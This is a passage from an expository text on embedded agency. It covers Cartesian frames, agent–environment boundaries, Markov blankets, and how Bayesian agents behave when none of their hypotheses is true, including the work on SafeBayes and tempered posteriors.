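All five agents still receive each percept as a definite symbol and have unlimited computing power. The reflective oracle replaces one kind of unlimited power with another. An agent can use it to get information about a program's output without running the program, so the agent remains close to logically omniscient.

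Wyeth and Hutter regard limit-computability as a real advantage of the reflective version of AIXI, because one can run a program that approximates it and stop at any time for a provisional answer. Exact AIXI may not be computable even in this weak sense. However, nobody can say how long the program for the reflective version must run before its answers are any good. Wyeth and Hutter also call the lack of any limit on computation a serious limitation, and say that it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. An agent that can consult the oracle about any program has little to gain from a faster processor. It also has no reason to worry about overheating in Soares's game, because consulting the oracle takes no time and gives off no heat.

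## Treating the boundary as a choice of description

One reply to the criticism of separation treats the line between agent and environment as a choice of description rather than a fact about the world. Someone describing the world can draw the line around a person, a person and their tools, or one part of a brain, and each line gives a different account of who is choosing what. Garrabrant, who co-wrote the *Embedded Agency* survey, developed the most detailed version of this reply in *Cartesian Frames* (2020), a mathematical theory of such lines. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) presented part of the theory to philosophers in a paper with the same title.

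### Options, environments and worlds

Let $W$ be a set of possible worlds. A *Cartesian frame* over $W$ is a triple

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W,$$

where $A$ is a set of options for the agent, $E$ is a set of options for the environment, and the function gives the world that results from each pair. A finite frame is a matrix with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns and worlds in the cells. It looks like Savage's table for the omelet, but an option is a way the agent can be, not a signal that it sends through a channel. The frame has no percepts and no clock. Within a frame the agent is separate from its environment and chooses freely, which is why the frames are "Cartesian", but many frames fit the same set of worlds.

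In Garrabrant's umbrella example, Anna may carry an umbrella or leave it at home, on a day that may be rainy or sunny. The four possible worlds are $ur$ (umbrella, rain), $us$ (umbrella, sun), $nr$ (no umbrella, rain) and $ns$ (no umbrella, sun). If Anna has to decide without knowing the weather, her frame has only the first two rows below. If she can look outside first, it has all four.

| Anna's option | Rain | Sun |
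|---|---|---|
| Carry it | $ur$ | $us$ |
| Leave it | $nr$ | $ns$ |
| Carry it only if it rains | $ur$ | $ns$ |
| Carry it only if it is sunny | $nr$ | $us$ |

An event is a set of worlds. The agent can *ensure* an event if some row lies entirely inside it, and *prevent* it if some row lies entirely outside it. The agent *controls* an event if it can do both. With two rows, Anna controls only whether she has the umbrella, but with four she also controls whether it matches the weather, the event $\{ur, ns\}$. The last two rows look like combinations of the first two, but neither pair is more basic in the theory. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out that one could equally start from "match the rain" and "match the sun" and build the first two rows from those.

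### Observing as a property of options

In AIXI, to observe something is to receive a symbol. In a Cartesian frame, it is to have certain options. The agent can *observe* an event $S$ if, for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it also has an option $a$ that amounts to "$a_0$ if $S$, otherwise $a_1$". Formally, for every $e$ in $E$,

$$a \cdot e \in S \Rightarrow a \cdot e = a_0 \cdot e, \qquad a \cdot e \notin S \Rightarrow a \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e .$$

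If the event is rain, $a_0$ is "carry it" and $a_1$ is "leave it", the required row is $ur, ns$. Anna has that row if she can look outside, but not otherwise. With four rows, she also has the required row for every other pair of options, so she can observe whether it is raining.

This definition does not need a point where a signal stops being external and becomes an observation, which Jeffrey could not find between the retina and the visual cortex. But it gives no rule for how Anna's beliefs should change. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities to future work, so the theory is not yet an alternative to conditioning or Jeffrey's rule. The definition also makes observation all or nothing. Someone who can only guess at the colour of a cloth by candlelight cannot observe the colour in this sense, because they have no option that is guaranteed to do one thing if the cloth is green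 and another if it is blue.

Garrabrant proves that if the environment has at least one option, no event is both observable and controllable. If the agent controls $S$, it has a row $a_1$ that ensures $S$ and a row $a_0$ that prevents it. To observe $S$, it would also need a row that copies $a_0$ if $S$ happens and $a_1$ if it doesn't. In any column where this row makes $S$ happen, it must give the same world as $a_0$, in which $S$ does not happen. In any column where it prevents $S$, it must give the same world as $a_1$, in which $S$ happens. Both cases are contradictions, so no such row can exist.

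The proof requires only one column in which the agent's choice affects $S$, so it gives a stronger result that an observable event must contain all or none of each column. Suppose Anna, who can look outside, gains the power to clear the clouds and carry her umbrella in sunshine. This adds the row $us, us$. She still does not control rain, because she can't ensure it, but she can no longer observe it either, because the "rain" column now contains a sunny world. A related theorem covers events that the agent can ensure but perhaps not prevent. If the agent has at least one option, it can both ensure and observe an event only when every world in the matrix belongs to that event, which means the event was going to happen anyway.

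These theorems depend on an unusual sense of "observe", which describes what an agent is free to make its choices depend on. Garrabrant adds a third column to Anna's four rows, for the case where a meteor strikes before she is born. Every row gives the same world, $m$, in that column, so Anna now controls nothing. She can still ensure that she carries an umbrella if there is no meteor. By the definition, she can also observe whether the meteor strikes, although she never exists if it does. All her options have the same result in the meteor column, so any policy conditional on the meteor is trivially available to her. By the same reasoning, a rock with only one option can observe everything without having learned anything.

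### Moving the line and changing the detail

The theory's main advantage over AIXI is that it can redraw the line. Think of Anna as a team of two parts, one that decides what to do if it rains and one that decides what to do if it is sunny. For the first part, the second belongs to the environment:

| First part's option | Rain | Sun, second part carries | Sun, second part leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
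| Carry it in rain | $ur$ | $us$ | $ns$ |
| Leave it in rain | $nr$ | $us$ | $ns$ |

The four worlds are the same as before, but part of Anna's mind now counts as environment. Garrabrant and colleagues call this operation *externalizing*. The part that remains in the agent is a *subagent* of Anna, as a sales department is a subagent of a corporation. *Internalizing* moves a choice from the environment to the agent. An agent can also become a subagent of its earlier self by giving up some options, as when a driver choosing among three roads commits to avoiding one.

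One can also change how much detail the worlds contain. In an example from the same paper, an agent may ask for chocolate and otherwise gets an apple or an orange, depending on what is available. If it values both fruits at 2 and chocolate at 3, one can replace the three snacks with those two numbers. The kind of fruit then no longer matters, so the four columns that recorded the available fruit and whether there was chocolate reduce to two. Savage left open the question of what guarantees that the best act in a small world is also the best in a larger one. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that such operations will help with this question, though the operations only make it precise and do not answer it.

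*Functors and Coarse Worlds*, a later part of Garrabrant's series, explains that the level of detail also affects what an agent can observe. Suppose each world also records whether Anna looked out of the window. Her first two options don't involve looking and her last two do. To observe rain, she now needs a row that gives "umbrella, rain, didn't look" and "no umbrella, sun, didn't look". She has no such row, because she can match her choice to the weather only by looking. Deleting the record of looking makes rain observable again.

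This creates a difficulty for embedded agents, whose observations are physical processes that leave traces. Suppose the worlds are so detailed that no two of Anna's options ever lead to the same world in the same column. Let $S$ be an event that happens in some columns and not in others. To observe $S$, Anna needs a row that matches $a_0$ in at least one column and $a_1$ in at least one other. Since no two rows match in any column, that row would have to be both $a_0$ and $a_1$, which is impossible if they are different options. So if she has two or more options, she can observe only events that are certain or impossible. A full physical description would probably have this much detail, since Anna's brain would be in a different state if she carried an umbrella because of the rain than if she would have carried it anyway. On this theory, an agent with more than one option can therefore observe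 an uncertain event only if the description omits some detail.

### Is agency itself relative?

Using a Cartesian frame requires assuming that something in the world makes choices. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on prior commitments that the system itself does not determine. They call a set of such commitments a *reference frame*. Under the definition they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

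In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, the stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. In a learning program, one can draw the boundary around an entire neural network and its random-number generator or around only the last few layers, and the best policy may differ between the two. The source of an action also depends on which variables one includes in a causal model. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20°, and its behaviour cannot refute that description. No system's behaviour can settle what its goal is, because any behaviour is optimal if the reward is always zero. A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

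Abel and colleagues offer these as philosophical arguments and leave a formal definition and proof for later. The examples show that reasonable frames can disagree about the same system, but not that all frames are equally good or that they have no fixed relations to one another. In physics, a car's speed depends on the frame, but rules for converting between frames ensure that all observers agree about whether it hits a wall.

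Garrabrant's theory has a partial counterpart to such rules. A *morphism* from a frame $(A, E, \cdot)$ to a frame $(B, F, \star)$ consists of functions $g: A \to B$ and $h: F \to E$ such that $a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$ for every $a$ and $f$. If one exists, the second agent is at least as strong as the first. There is a morphism from the Anna who cannot look outside to the Anna who can, because the second Anna's frame contains both rows of the first Anna's frame. There is none in the other direction, because the first Anna's frame has no row that $ur, ns$ can map to. Once someone has specified the two frames, whether a morphism exists between them is a mathematical fact.

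### Markov blankets

Cognitive scientists have argued about boundaries in terms of *Markov blankets*. In a statistical model, a set of variables $B$ is a blanket between internal variables $I$ and external variables $X$ if the two are independent given $B$:

$$P(I, X \mid B) = P(I \mid B)\,P(X \mid B).$$

Suppose the weather affects the temperature of a room, the room affects a thermometer, and the thermometer sets off an alarm. Once you know the thermometer's reading, knowing the weather or the room's temperature doesn't help you predict the alarm, so the thermometer is a blanket around the alarm. In a model that leaves out the thermometer, the room's temperature is the blanket. In a model that keeps the thermometer and adds a power supply that both the heating and the alarm depend on, the blanket has to include both the thermometer and the power supply.

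The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, a theory of life and mind, uses Markov blankets to define the boundary between an agent and its environment. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) object that this turns a modelling tool into a feature of the world, since a blanket in someone's model of an organism does not by itself show that the organism has a boundary there. In a 2021 summary of the paper, co-author Baltieri calls the original tools "Pearl blankets", after Judea Pearl, and contrasts them with the seemingly realist use of blankets in Friston's theory.

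The journal published the paper with several dozen commentaries. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but see a continuum between tools and real boundaries. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, challenge the paper's view of blankets. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) goes further than the original paper and argues that even if one accepts Friston's blankets, they do not achieve what his supporters want from them. Spector and Graham (2022) complain that the free energy principle does not specify which variables to use.

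The alarm example suggests a position between the two camps. Someone has to choose the variables, but that choice does not determine whether the independence holds. A person who leaves the power supply out of the blanket, in a building where it affects the alarm, will make bad predictions about the alarm. But even when the independence holds, it does not show that the thing inside the blanket is an agent, since an alarm has a blanket too.

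### Who draws the line

Frames answer part of the criticism, because using one doesn't commit anyone to the claim that an agent is really separate from its world. Frames can also represent cases that Hutter's framework cannot. In Soares's game with the box of prizes, "search for the code and send it" and "send the code from memory" can be different rows, with payoffs of 0 and 10. But Carla can choose the second row and Ben can't, and whoever writes the matrix has to know that already. The five-and-ten problem is similar. Emmy's frame has a world in the cell for each bill, so she never has to divide by zero. If she is a deterministic program, though, only one of her rows will ever occur, and the theory takes the contents of the other as given.

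The definition of observation is also demanding for a small agent. An agent that can observe two events can observe every logical combination of them. So if it can observe each digit of a number, it can also observe whether the number is prime, however long the number is, which again requires logical omniscience. And if Anna can observe ten independent yes-or-no facts before deciding about her umbrella, she needs a row for every way of assigning "carry" or "leave" to the 1,024 possible combinations. That is $2^{1024}$ options, or about $10^{308}$, far more than any brain could represent one by one. A realistic agent has only the policies it can compute, so under the strict definition it may observe almost nothing.

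A theorist who chooses the frame from outside the world is in the position of Orseau and Ring's programmers, whose choice the model doesn't explain. An embedded agent has to choose the frame itself. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), another commentary on the Markov blanket paper, argues that an agent must represent its own boundary and its relationship with the world to work out the consequences of its actions. The commentary therefore places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". For an embedded agent, the beholder is a physical thing with limited memory, and it faces the problem of naturalized induction because it has to find itself in its own model.

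Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that one should describe a system as an agent when it is useful to do so. An agent could follow this advice by starting with a boundary that evolution or an engineer gave it and redrawing it when its predictions fail, without first comparing every possible boundary. To discover that a magnet is disturbing its circuits, for example, the agent has to try a frame in which the circuits belong to the environment. It can do that only if it can represent such a frame and has some reason to doubt its current one.

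## When no hypothesis is true

An agent that doubts its current description of the world may have no true one to replace it with. Conditioning moves probability between hypotheses the agent already has and never adds a new one. If all of them are false, more evidence can't lead the agent to the truth. Statisticians call the lack of a true hypothesis *misspecification*, and it is common in science because most models leave something out. Demski and Garrabrant argue that embedded agents can't avoid it. Emmy is part of her world and therefore smaller than it, so the true world can't be among her hypotheses.

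### The argument from size

The last step of that argument doesn't follow, because a short description can specify a very large world. The rules of the Game of Life fit in a few sentences, but they govern an infinite grid. A more extreme example is a program that runs every possible program by taking turns: one step of the first, then one step each of the first and second, and so on. It is short, but the world it describes contains every agent that a computer could run, including agents that have this very program in memory. Such an agent would possess an exact description of the world it lives in. (To predict its percepts, it would also need to know where in that world its camera is, and this address could be much longer than the program.)

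Demski and Garrabrant support the step by saying that an agent can't hold a fully detailed model of the world, since that model would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent. This is true of a model that stores each detail separately, but a program can generate the details as it runs. The real difficulty is time, as it was for Soares's time-limited inductor, because a simulation that includes the agent's own computing can't stay ahead of the events it is meant to predict.

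Later in their survey, they grant that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. They add that this isn't what it usually means for a Bayesian to know something. To condition on a percept, an agent needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to it. If the agent can't calculate that probability for the true hypothesis, it can't use the percept to favor that hypothesis. The argument from size is therefore mainly an argument against logical omniscience. It counts against realizability only if the agent must also be able to run its hypotheses, as Soares requires.

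A better argument for misspecification doesn't depend on size, but it uses a guarantee that conditioning keeps even when every hypothesis is false.

### The guarantee that survives

An agent's *log loss* is the logarithmic score from Solomonoff's problem with the sign reversed. For each percept, the loss is $-\ln p$ *nats*, where $p$ is the probability the agent gave that percept. The loss is 0 when $p$ is 1, 0.69 nats when $p$ is 1/2, and 6.9 nats when $p$ is 1/1,000.

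The probability that a Bayesian agent gives to a whole sequence of percepts $e$ is an average over its hypotheses, weighted by the prior $\pi$. That average can't be smaller than any one of its terms:

$$P(e) = \sum_{h'} \pi(h')\,P(e \mid h') \;\ge\; \pi(h)\,P(e \mid h).$$

Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

$$-\ln P(e) \;\le\; -\ln P(e \mid h) + \ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)}.$$

The left side is the agent's total log loss if it conditions after each percept, and the first term on the right is the total log loss of hypothesis $h$. The agent's total therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis $h$ by at most $\ln(1/\pi(h))$. For a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1,000, the excess is at most about 6.9 nats over the agent's life. Over 10,000 predictions, that averages less than 0.001 nats per prediction.

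This derivation doesn't assume that any hypothesis is true. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and of their probabilities as how much the agent trusts them. On this reading, AIXI doesn't have to assume that the world is computable. Its predictions will be almost as good as those of any computable expert, whatever the world is like. But if all the experts are bad, the agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as the least bad one.

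The argument for misspecification starts from an example in which someone maps the route of an unfinished road, and the construction team looks at the map and builds the road to prove it wrong. For an agent that predicts bits, the equivalent is an environment that reads the agent's probabilities and always outputs the bit the agent considered less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. The agent loses at least 0.693 nats on each bit, and so at least 6.93 nats over ten bits. If a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1,000 predicted this sequence perfectly, the guarantee would limit the agent's total loss to 6.91 nats, which is less than it loses over those ten bits. A smaller prior would only delay the contradiction, so no hypothesis that predicts the sequence perfectly can be in the space.

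If a computer can run the agent, a computer can also run this environment. Every computable Bayesian predictor therefore has a computable environment missing from its hypothesis space. This doesn't show that our world is such an environment for any particular agent, but an agent whose rivals can read its forecasts should take the possibility seriously.

### Good predictions and bad beliefs

The guarantee covers the agent's total log loss on the percepts it actually receives. Demski and Garrabrant list several failures it doesn't rule out: the agent's beliefs may never converge, its probabilities may not match frequencies, its estimates of averages and hidden variables may be badly wrong, and it may misidentify causes.

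A belief about a hidden variable can be wrong even if the agent's predictions are as good as possible. Suppose Anna weighs 70 kg, and her scales read 3 kg too high, with a random error of about 1 kg. All her hypotheses treat the scales as accurate on average. If she starts with no strong opinion about her weight, then after 100 weighings she will predict the next reading as well as anyone could, but she will be confident that she weighs 73 kg, give or take 0.1 kg.

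Estimates of averages can fail because errors about rare events add little to log loss. Suppose one insurance policy in 10,000 leads to a claim of \$100 million, but the insurer's best hypothesis puts the rate at one in a million. This error adds less than 0.0004 nats per policy to the insurer's expected log loss. But the claims actually cost an average of \$10,000 per policy, while the insurer expects \$100.

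Errors about causes matter most when the agent acts. Ben has noticed that storms follow a low reading on his barometer. He has one hypothesis on which a falling needle causes storms and another on which the two are unrelated, but none on which low air pressure causes both. He will become nearly certain that the needle causes storms, and he will forecast them well. The mistake does him no harm until he tries to prevent a storm by pushing the needle up. The log-loss guarantee gave him no reason to expect that to work, because he had only watched the needle and never moved it.

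For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't show whether AIXI would act well without realizability, and Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody knows. Both optimality results they describe for its actions assume realizability. One is that AIXI gets the highest expected reward if the environment is drawn from Solomonoff's prior, but this is close to AIXI's definition. The other is that a version of AIXI that uses Thompson sampling eventually acts optimally in any environment that a randomised program could produce.

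A defender of the Bayesian agent can reply that every theory idealises, and that an agent whose hypotheses are close to the truth should end up with beliefs close to the truth. Demski and Garrabrant don't object to theories that nobody can run, and they think we can learn something from AIXI about agents whose hypotheses are approximately good enough. But they also think embedded agents face problems of a different kind. How well the defender's reply works depends on what "close" means and on whether conditioning finds the closest hypothesis.

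### The closest hypothesis

The usual measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If $P^*$ is the true distribution of an observation $x$, the divergence of a hypothesis $h$ from it is

$$D(P^* \,\|\, P_h) = \sum_x P^*(x)\,\ln\frac{P^*(x)}{P_h(x)}.$$

This is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with $h$ instead of the true probabilities. It is zero only if $h$ matches them.

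The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that if observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and certain technical conditions hold, a Bayesian's probability concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. Each observation changes the log odds between two hypotheses by an amount whose average is the difference between their divergences, so over many observations the changes add up in favour of the closer hypothesis.

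Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and an agent considers only two hypotheses, 0.2 and 0.8, which it initially treats as equally likely. Their divergences are 0.38 and 0.10, so each toss adds about 0.28, on average, to the log odds in favour of 0.8. After 100 tosses, the log odds average about 28, or odds of about a trillion to one. The agent is now almost certain of the closer hypothesis, but that hypothesis is false, and the agent will keep giving heads a probability of 80% although heads come up 60% of the time.

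In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) use the same pair of hypotheses to show that misspecification also slows learning. After 50 tosses of this coin, there is about a one in ten chance that heads have not outnumbered tails, and the agent then has no reason to prefer 0.8. If the true probability were 0.8, that chance would be less than one in 10,000.

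### A coin that keeps changing the agent's mind

Berk's theorem doesn't determine what happens when two hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose the coin is fair, and the agent's only hypotheses are 0.4 and 0.6, with equal priors. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 3/2, which adds 0.405 to the log odds, and each tail subtracts the same amount. The log odds therefore take a random walk with no tendency to go either way. After $n$ tosses, their typical distance from zero is $0.405\sqrt{n}$.

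| Tosses | Typical distance of the log odds from zero | Corresponding odds | Average number of times heads and tails have been level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 58 to 1 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 41 | about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1 | 79 |
| 1,000,000 | 405 | about $10^{176}$ to 1 | 797 |

A random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often, so the agent never stops changing its mind. The changes become rarer, and the agent becomes more confident between them. At the 10,000th toss, there is about a 91% chance that it is more than 99% sure of one of its two false hypotheses. While it is confident in the 0.6 hypothesis, it gives heads a probability of about 60%, but heads comes up only half the time. The agent is neither settled nor calibrated, so it fails both tests that Demski proposed for radical probabilism.

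This has little effect on log loss. Each hypothesis loses about 0.02 nats per toss more than the truth would, and the agent's total loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than 0.69 nats. The agent therefore predicts tosses well enough if low log loss is all it needs, but its beliefs would be a poor guide to whether it should bet heavily on the claim that the coin favours heads.

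The tie between the hypotheses is a special case, but a near tie can look the same for a long time. If the true probability of heads were 0.501, it would take about 250,000 tosses for the steady drift towards 0.6 to become as large as the typical random swing. Grünwald and van Ommen connect this kind of overconfidence to the *fair balance paradox*, which Yang described in 2007. Yang conjectured that the paradox explains why Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees can overstate the certainty of their results.

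Adding the hypothesis 0.5, or every probability between 0.4 and 0.6, would solve the problem here, but filling in the gaps between hypotheses doesn't always help.

### Regression with points that are too easy

Grünwald and van Ommen tested standard Bayesian methods on linear regression, the task of predicting a number $Y$ from a list of inputs $X_1, X_2, \ldots$. In their main simulations, each hypothesis models $Y$ as a weighted sum of the first $p$ inputs plus random noise, for some $p$ from 0 to 50. The weights and the noise variance can take a continuous range of values, but under every hypothesis the variance is the same at every data point.

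They broke this assumption with a coin toss. On heads, the inputs and $Y$ are all exactly zero. On tails, the inputs are random and

$$Y = 0.1\,(X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4) + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has a variance of 1/20. For comparison, they also ran a version in which the assumption is true. It has no zero points, and the noise has a variance of 1/40 throughout, which equals the average of the two kinds of point in the first version.

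Even when the assumption is false, the hypothesis space contains an excellent approximation. It has the right four inputs and weights, and sets the variance to 1/40. It has the smallest divergence from the truth, makes the best predictions of $Y$, and correctly estimates its own average error. Its only flaw is that it assumes the same noise at every point. The zero points lie exactly where this hypothesis predicts, so one would expect them to do little harm. They carry little information, so learning might need about twice as much data.

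In fact, they make the inference much worse. Standard Bayes did very well when the assumption was true, but when it was false, the squared error of Bayes's predictions was about three times that of the best hypothesis until it had seen around 100 points. It preferred models with far too many inputs and overestimated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but took much longer if the models could use up to 100 inputs. The results suggest that it would never recover with an unlimited number, although Grünwald and van Ommen don't prove this. Grünwald and John Langford had proved in 2007 that this kind of failure can be permanent in a more artificial classification problem.

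The log-loss guarantee held throughout. Until about the 100th point, the agent's predictions even had a lower total log loss than those of the best single hypothesis. If the model and prior had been right, a lead as large as the one at around the 90th point would have had a probability below $e^{-30}$, or about one in ten trillion.

The agent achieved this by mixing complicated hypotheses. The mixture predicted $Y$ very precisely when the inputs were zero, which was true of half the points, and this gave it a large advantage in log loss. Its predictions of $Y$ at the other points were wrong, but the log loss this added was smaller than that advantage. Any single hypothesis in the space with low log loss also has low squared error, but a mixture of them doesn't have to, because it can be very different from every hypothesis in it.

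This is a serious problem for the defender who hoped that nearly true hypotheses would lead to nearly true beliefs. The agent had an excellent hypothesis, gave it a reasonable prior, and conditioned correctly, but it predicted $Y$ poorly for a long time. A robot reaching for where it expects an object to be would miss, regardless of its log loss.

However, Grünwald and van Ommen describe their test as "evilly chosen" and say that more work is needed to find out whether real data cause the same failure. The effect shrinks if the easy points also have a little noise. Several other standard ways of choosing a model, including forms of cross-validation, had severe problems with the same data, so the failure is not specific to Bayesian methods. Grünwald and van Ommen propose fixing the problem by giving the data less weight than Bayes' rule does.

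### The big world hypothesis

Some researchers in reinforcement learning, which studies how agents learn from reward, treat misspecification as permanent. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton called this view the *big world hypothesis*. It holds that the world is much bigger than the agent, so the agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution. On this view, the agent should instead keep adjusting an approximate solution to its latest experience, which Javed and Sutton call *tracking*.

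Tracking can be better than looking for the closest fixed hypothesis. Suppose the percepts alternate between blocks of 1,000 ones and blocks of 1,000 zeros, starting with ones. A Bayesian agent has two hypotheses: each bit is a one with probability 0.9, or each bit is a one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. During the first block, the log odds in favour of 0.9 rise by 2.2 at each step, to about 2,200. During the second block, they fall at the same rate and reach zero only at the end, so the agent expects a one every time and is always wrong. This cycle repeats, so the agent predicts only the blocks of ones correctly. An agent that remembers only the last bit and predicts it will repeat makes one mistake every 1,000 steps.

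A Bayesian can correctly reply that "the next bit usually repeats the last" is itself a hypothesis, and that an agent whose hypothesis space includes it would do just as well. But an agent with limited memory can't include every such rule. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) therefore proposes that learning should instead aim to minimise the average error over an infinite future, subject to a limit on the agent's capacity. Under this standard, it doesn't matter whether the agent's beliefs converge.

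Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, object that explicit limits on capacity can be arbitrary and can hide the benefits of making an agent larger. They instead derive a limit from the agent being part of its environment. The environment is an infinite world, such as the Game of Life, whose local rules are the same everywhere and can run any program. The agent is a machine that occupies a finite region of this world, and the world's rules carry out all of its computation. They prove that if the rest of the world affects the agent's region only through the agent's inputs, the two are equivalent to a learner and a partially observable environment of the usual kind. The separation between agent and environment is then a property of some regions, and the theory doesn't have to assume it for all of them.

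They also prove that there are always patterns of behaviour that such an agent can't produce. For example, a machine with ten on-off cells has only 1,024 internal states. If its input never changes, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps, so it can't produce a pattern that takes longer than that to repeat. This is a rigorous version of the claim that the agent is smaller than the world. But it doesn't show that the agent needs any of those patterns to describe its world.

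To show that an agent should never stop learning, Lewandowski and colleagues give it a goal they call *interactivity*:

$$I = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}),$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, either from nothing or with the past as a starting point. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero, because its future is simple. One that behaves at random also scores close to zero, because its past is no help in predicting its future. An agent that keeps repeating a random string of 1,000 bits scores about 1,000 over its next 1,000 outputs, but it needs enough memory to store the string. A larger agent can therefore achieve a higher score.

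Since no algorithm can compute $K$ in general, they replace it with prediction errors. The score becomes the error of a frozen copy of the agent's predictor minus the error of the same predictor when it keeps learning. They prove that an agent maximising this score is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. In their experiments, the agent observes only its own actions, so it has to behave in ways that its frozen predictor gets wrong and its learning predictor gets right. Agents with a standard nonlinear neural network soon failed at this. Agents with a deep linear network kept succeeding by producing slowly changing waves, and larger networks, especially deeper ones, scored higher.

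The theorem implies less about big worlds than it seems to. If the predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal and the score is zero by definition, whatever the world's size. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt as speculative. Whether an agent with a more ordinary goal needs to keep learning depends on the part of the world that affects that goal. An agent that only has to predict a lamp that alternates between on and off at each step can stop learning once it has found the pattern, even in an infinite world.

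## Repairs for a hypothesis space that lacks the truth

An agent that suspects all its hypotheses are false can still learn, but each of the available repairs gives up something that conditioning provides. The agent can update more slowly on the data, or test whether its hypotheses have failed as a group. It can also make room for hypotheses it hasn't thought of yet, or use hypotheses that describe only part of the world and leave the rest open.

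### Giving the data less weight

The smallest change to Bayes' rule is an exponent. A *tempered posterior* raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which statisticians call the *learning rate*:

$$P_\eta(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)^{\eta}\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')^{\eta}\,P(h')}.$$

If $\eta$ is 1, this is ordinary conditioning, and if $\eta$ is 0, the agent ignores the data. For values in between, each observation changes the log odds between two hypotheses by $\eta$ times the usual amount.

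The exponent can correct for a model that counts the same evidence too many times, as when Field's proposal treats each repeated glance in dim light as new evidence. If each glance would otherwise multiply the odds by 3/2, an exponent of 1/10 makes ten glances multiply them by only 3/2 in total.

The agent still needs to choose a rate. Grünwald and van Ommen propose *SafeBayes*, which learns the rate from the data. For each candidate rate, it goes through the data in order. At each new point, it draws a single hypothesis at random from the tempered posterior based on the earlier points, and calculates the log loss that hypothesis would have on the new point, averaged over the possible draws. It then picks the rate with the lowest total loss.

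SafeBayes scores individual hypotheses because a mixture can predict well even when the hypotheses in it don't, as happened in the regression simulations. For a fair coin, an even mixture of the hypotheses that heads has probability 0.4 and 0.6 gives the correct probability and has an expected log loss of 0.693 nats per toss, but one of the two drawn at random loses 0.714 on average. The gap disappears only when the posterior concentrates on hypotheses that make nearly the same predictions. When the ordinary posterior doesn't, SafeBayes tends to choose a small learning rate. Grünwald and van Ommen call its results on their regression data "quite encouraging".

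Tempering weakens the log-loss guarantee, so that the agent's total loss now exceeds that of a hypothesis with prior $\pi(h)$ by at most $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$. For a prior of 1/1,000 and a learning rate of 1/10, the limit rises from 6.9 nats to 69. The agent also loses its protection against Dutch books, since a bookmaker who knows the learning rate can exploit any plan that differs from conditioning. One could reply that an agent that thinks all its hypotheses are false shouldn't treat their probabilities as betting odds, but then it is unclear what those probabilities mean.

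A lower learning rate doesn't prevent every kind of overconfidence. If an agent's only hypotheses about a fair coin are that the probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6, then with a rate of 1/10 its odds after 10,000 tosses are typically about 58 to 1, which an ordinary Bayesian would reach after 100 tosses. After a million tosses they are about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1. SafeBayes can't find a better rate here except by luck, because the two hypotheses have the same average loss and so every rate has the same expected score.

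### Testing a model without an alternative

Tempering leaves the agent's hypothesis space unchanged. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013) that good Bayesian statisticians regularly revise theirs. They fit a model by conditioning, use it to simulate new data, and check whether the real data look like the simulations. If the two differ in some important way, they change the model.

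Suppose all of Anna's hypotheses treat the tosses of a coin as independent and differ only in the fixed probability of heads. She then sees 100 tosses that strictly alternate between heads and tails. Conditioning makes her confident that the probability of heads is close to 1/2, but the result doesn't reflect the alternating pattern. If she simulates 100 fair tosses, they will switch between heads and tails about 50 times, give or take 5, whereas her real data switched 99 times. The probability that a fair coin would alternate throughout is about $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$, so Anna rejects the model and looks for one in which each toss depends on the one before.

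This rejection is not a Bayesian update. The tosses are independent under every hypothesis in Anna's space, so the probability of independence is one both before and after she sees the data. Conditioning can show that 0.5 fits better than 0.8, but not that both belong to the wrong family.

A Bayesian might answer that Anna must have had alternation in mind, or she wouldn't have counted switches. If she had given it a prior of one in a billion, 100 tosses would have raised its odds to more than $10^{20}$ to 1 without any separate test. This answer works if she can list such patterns in advance. Gelman and Shalizi's approach is for people who can't, and who notice a model's faults only after comparing it with data.

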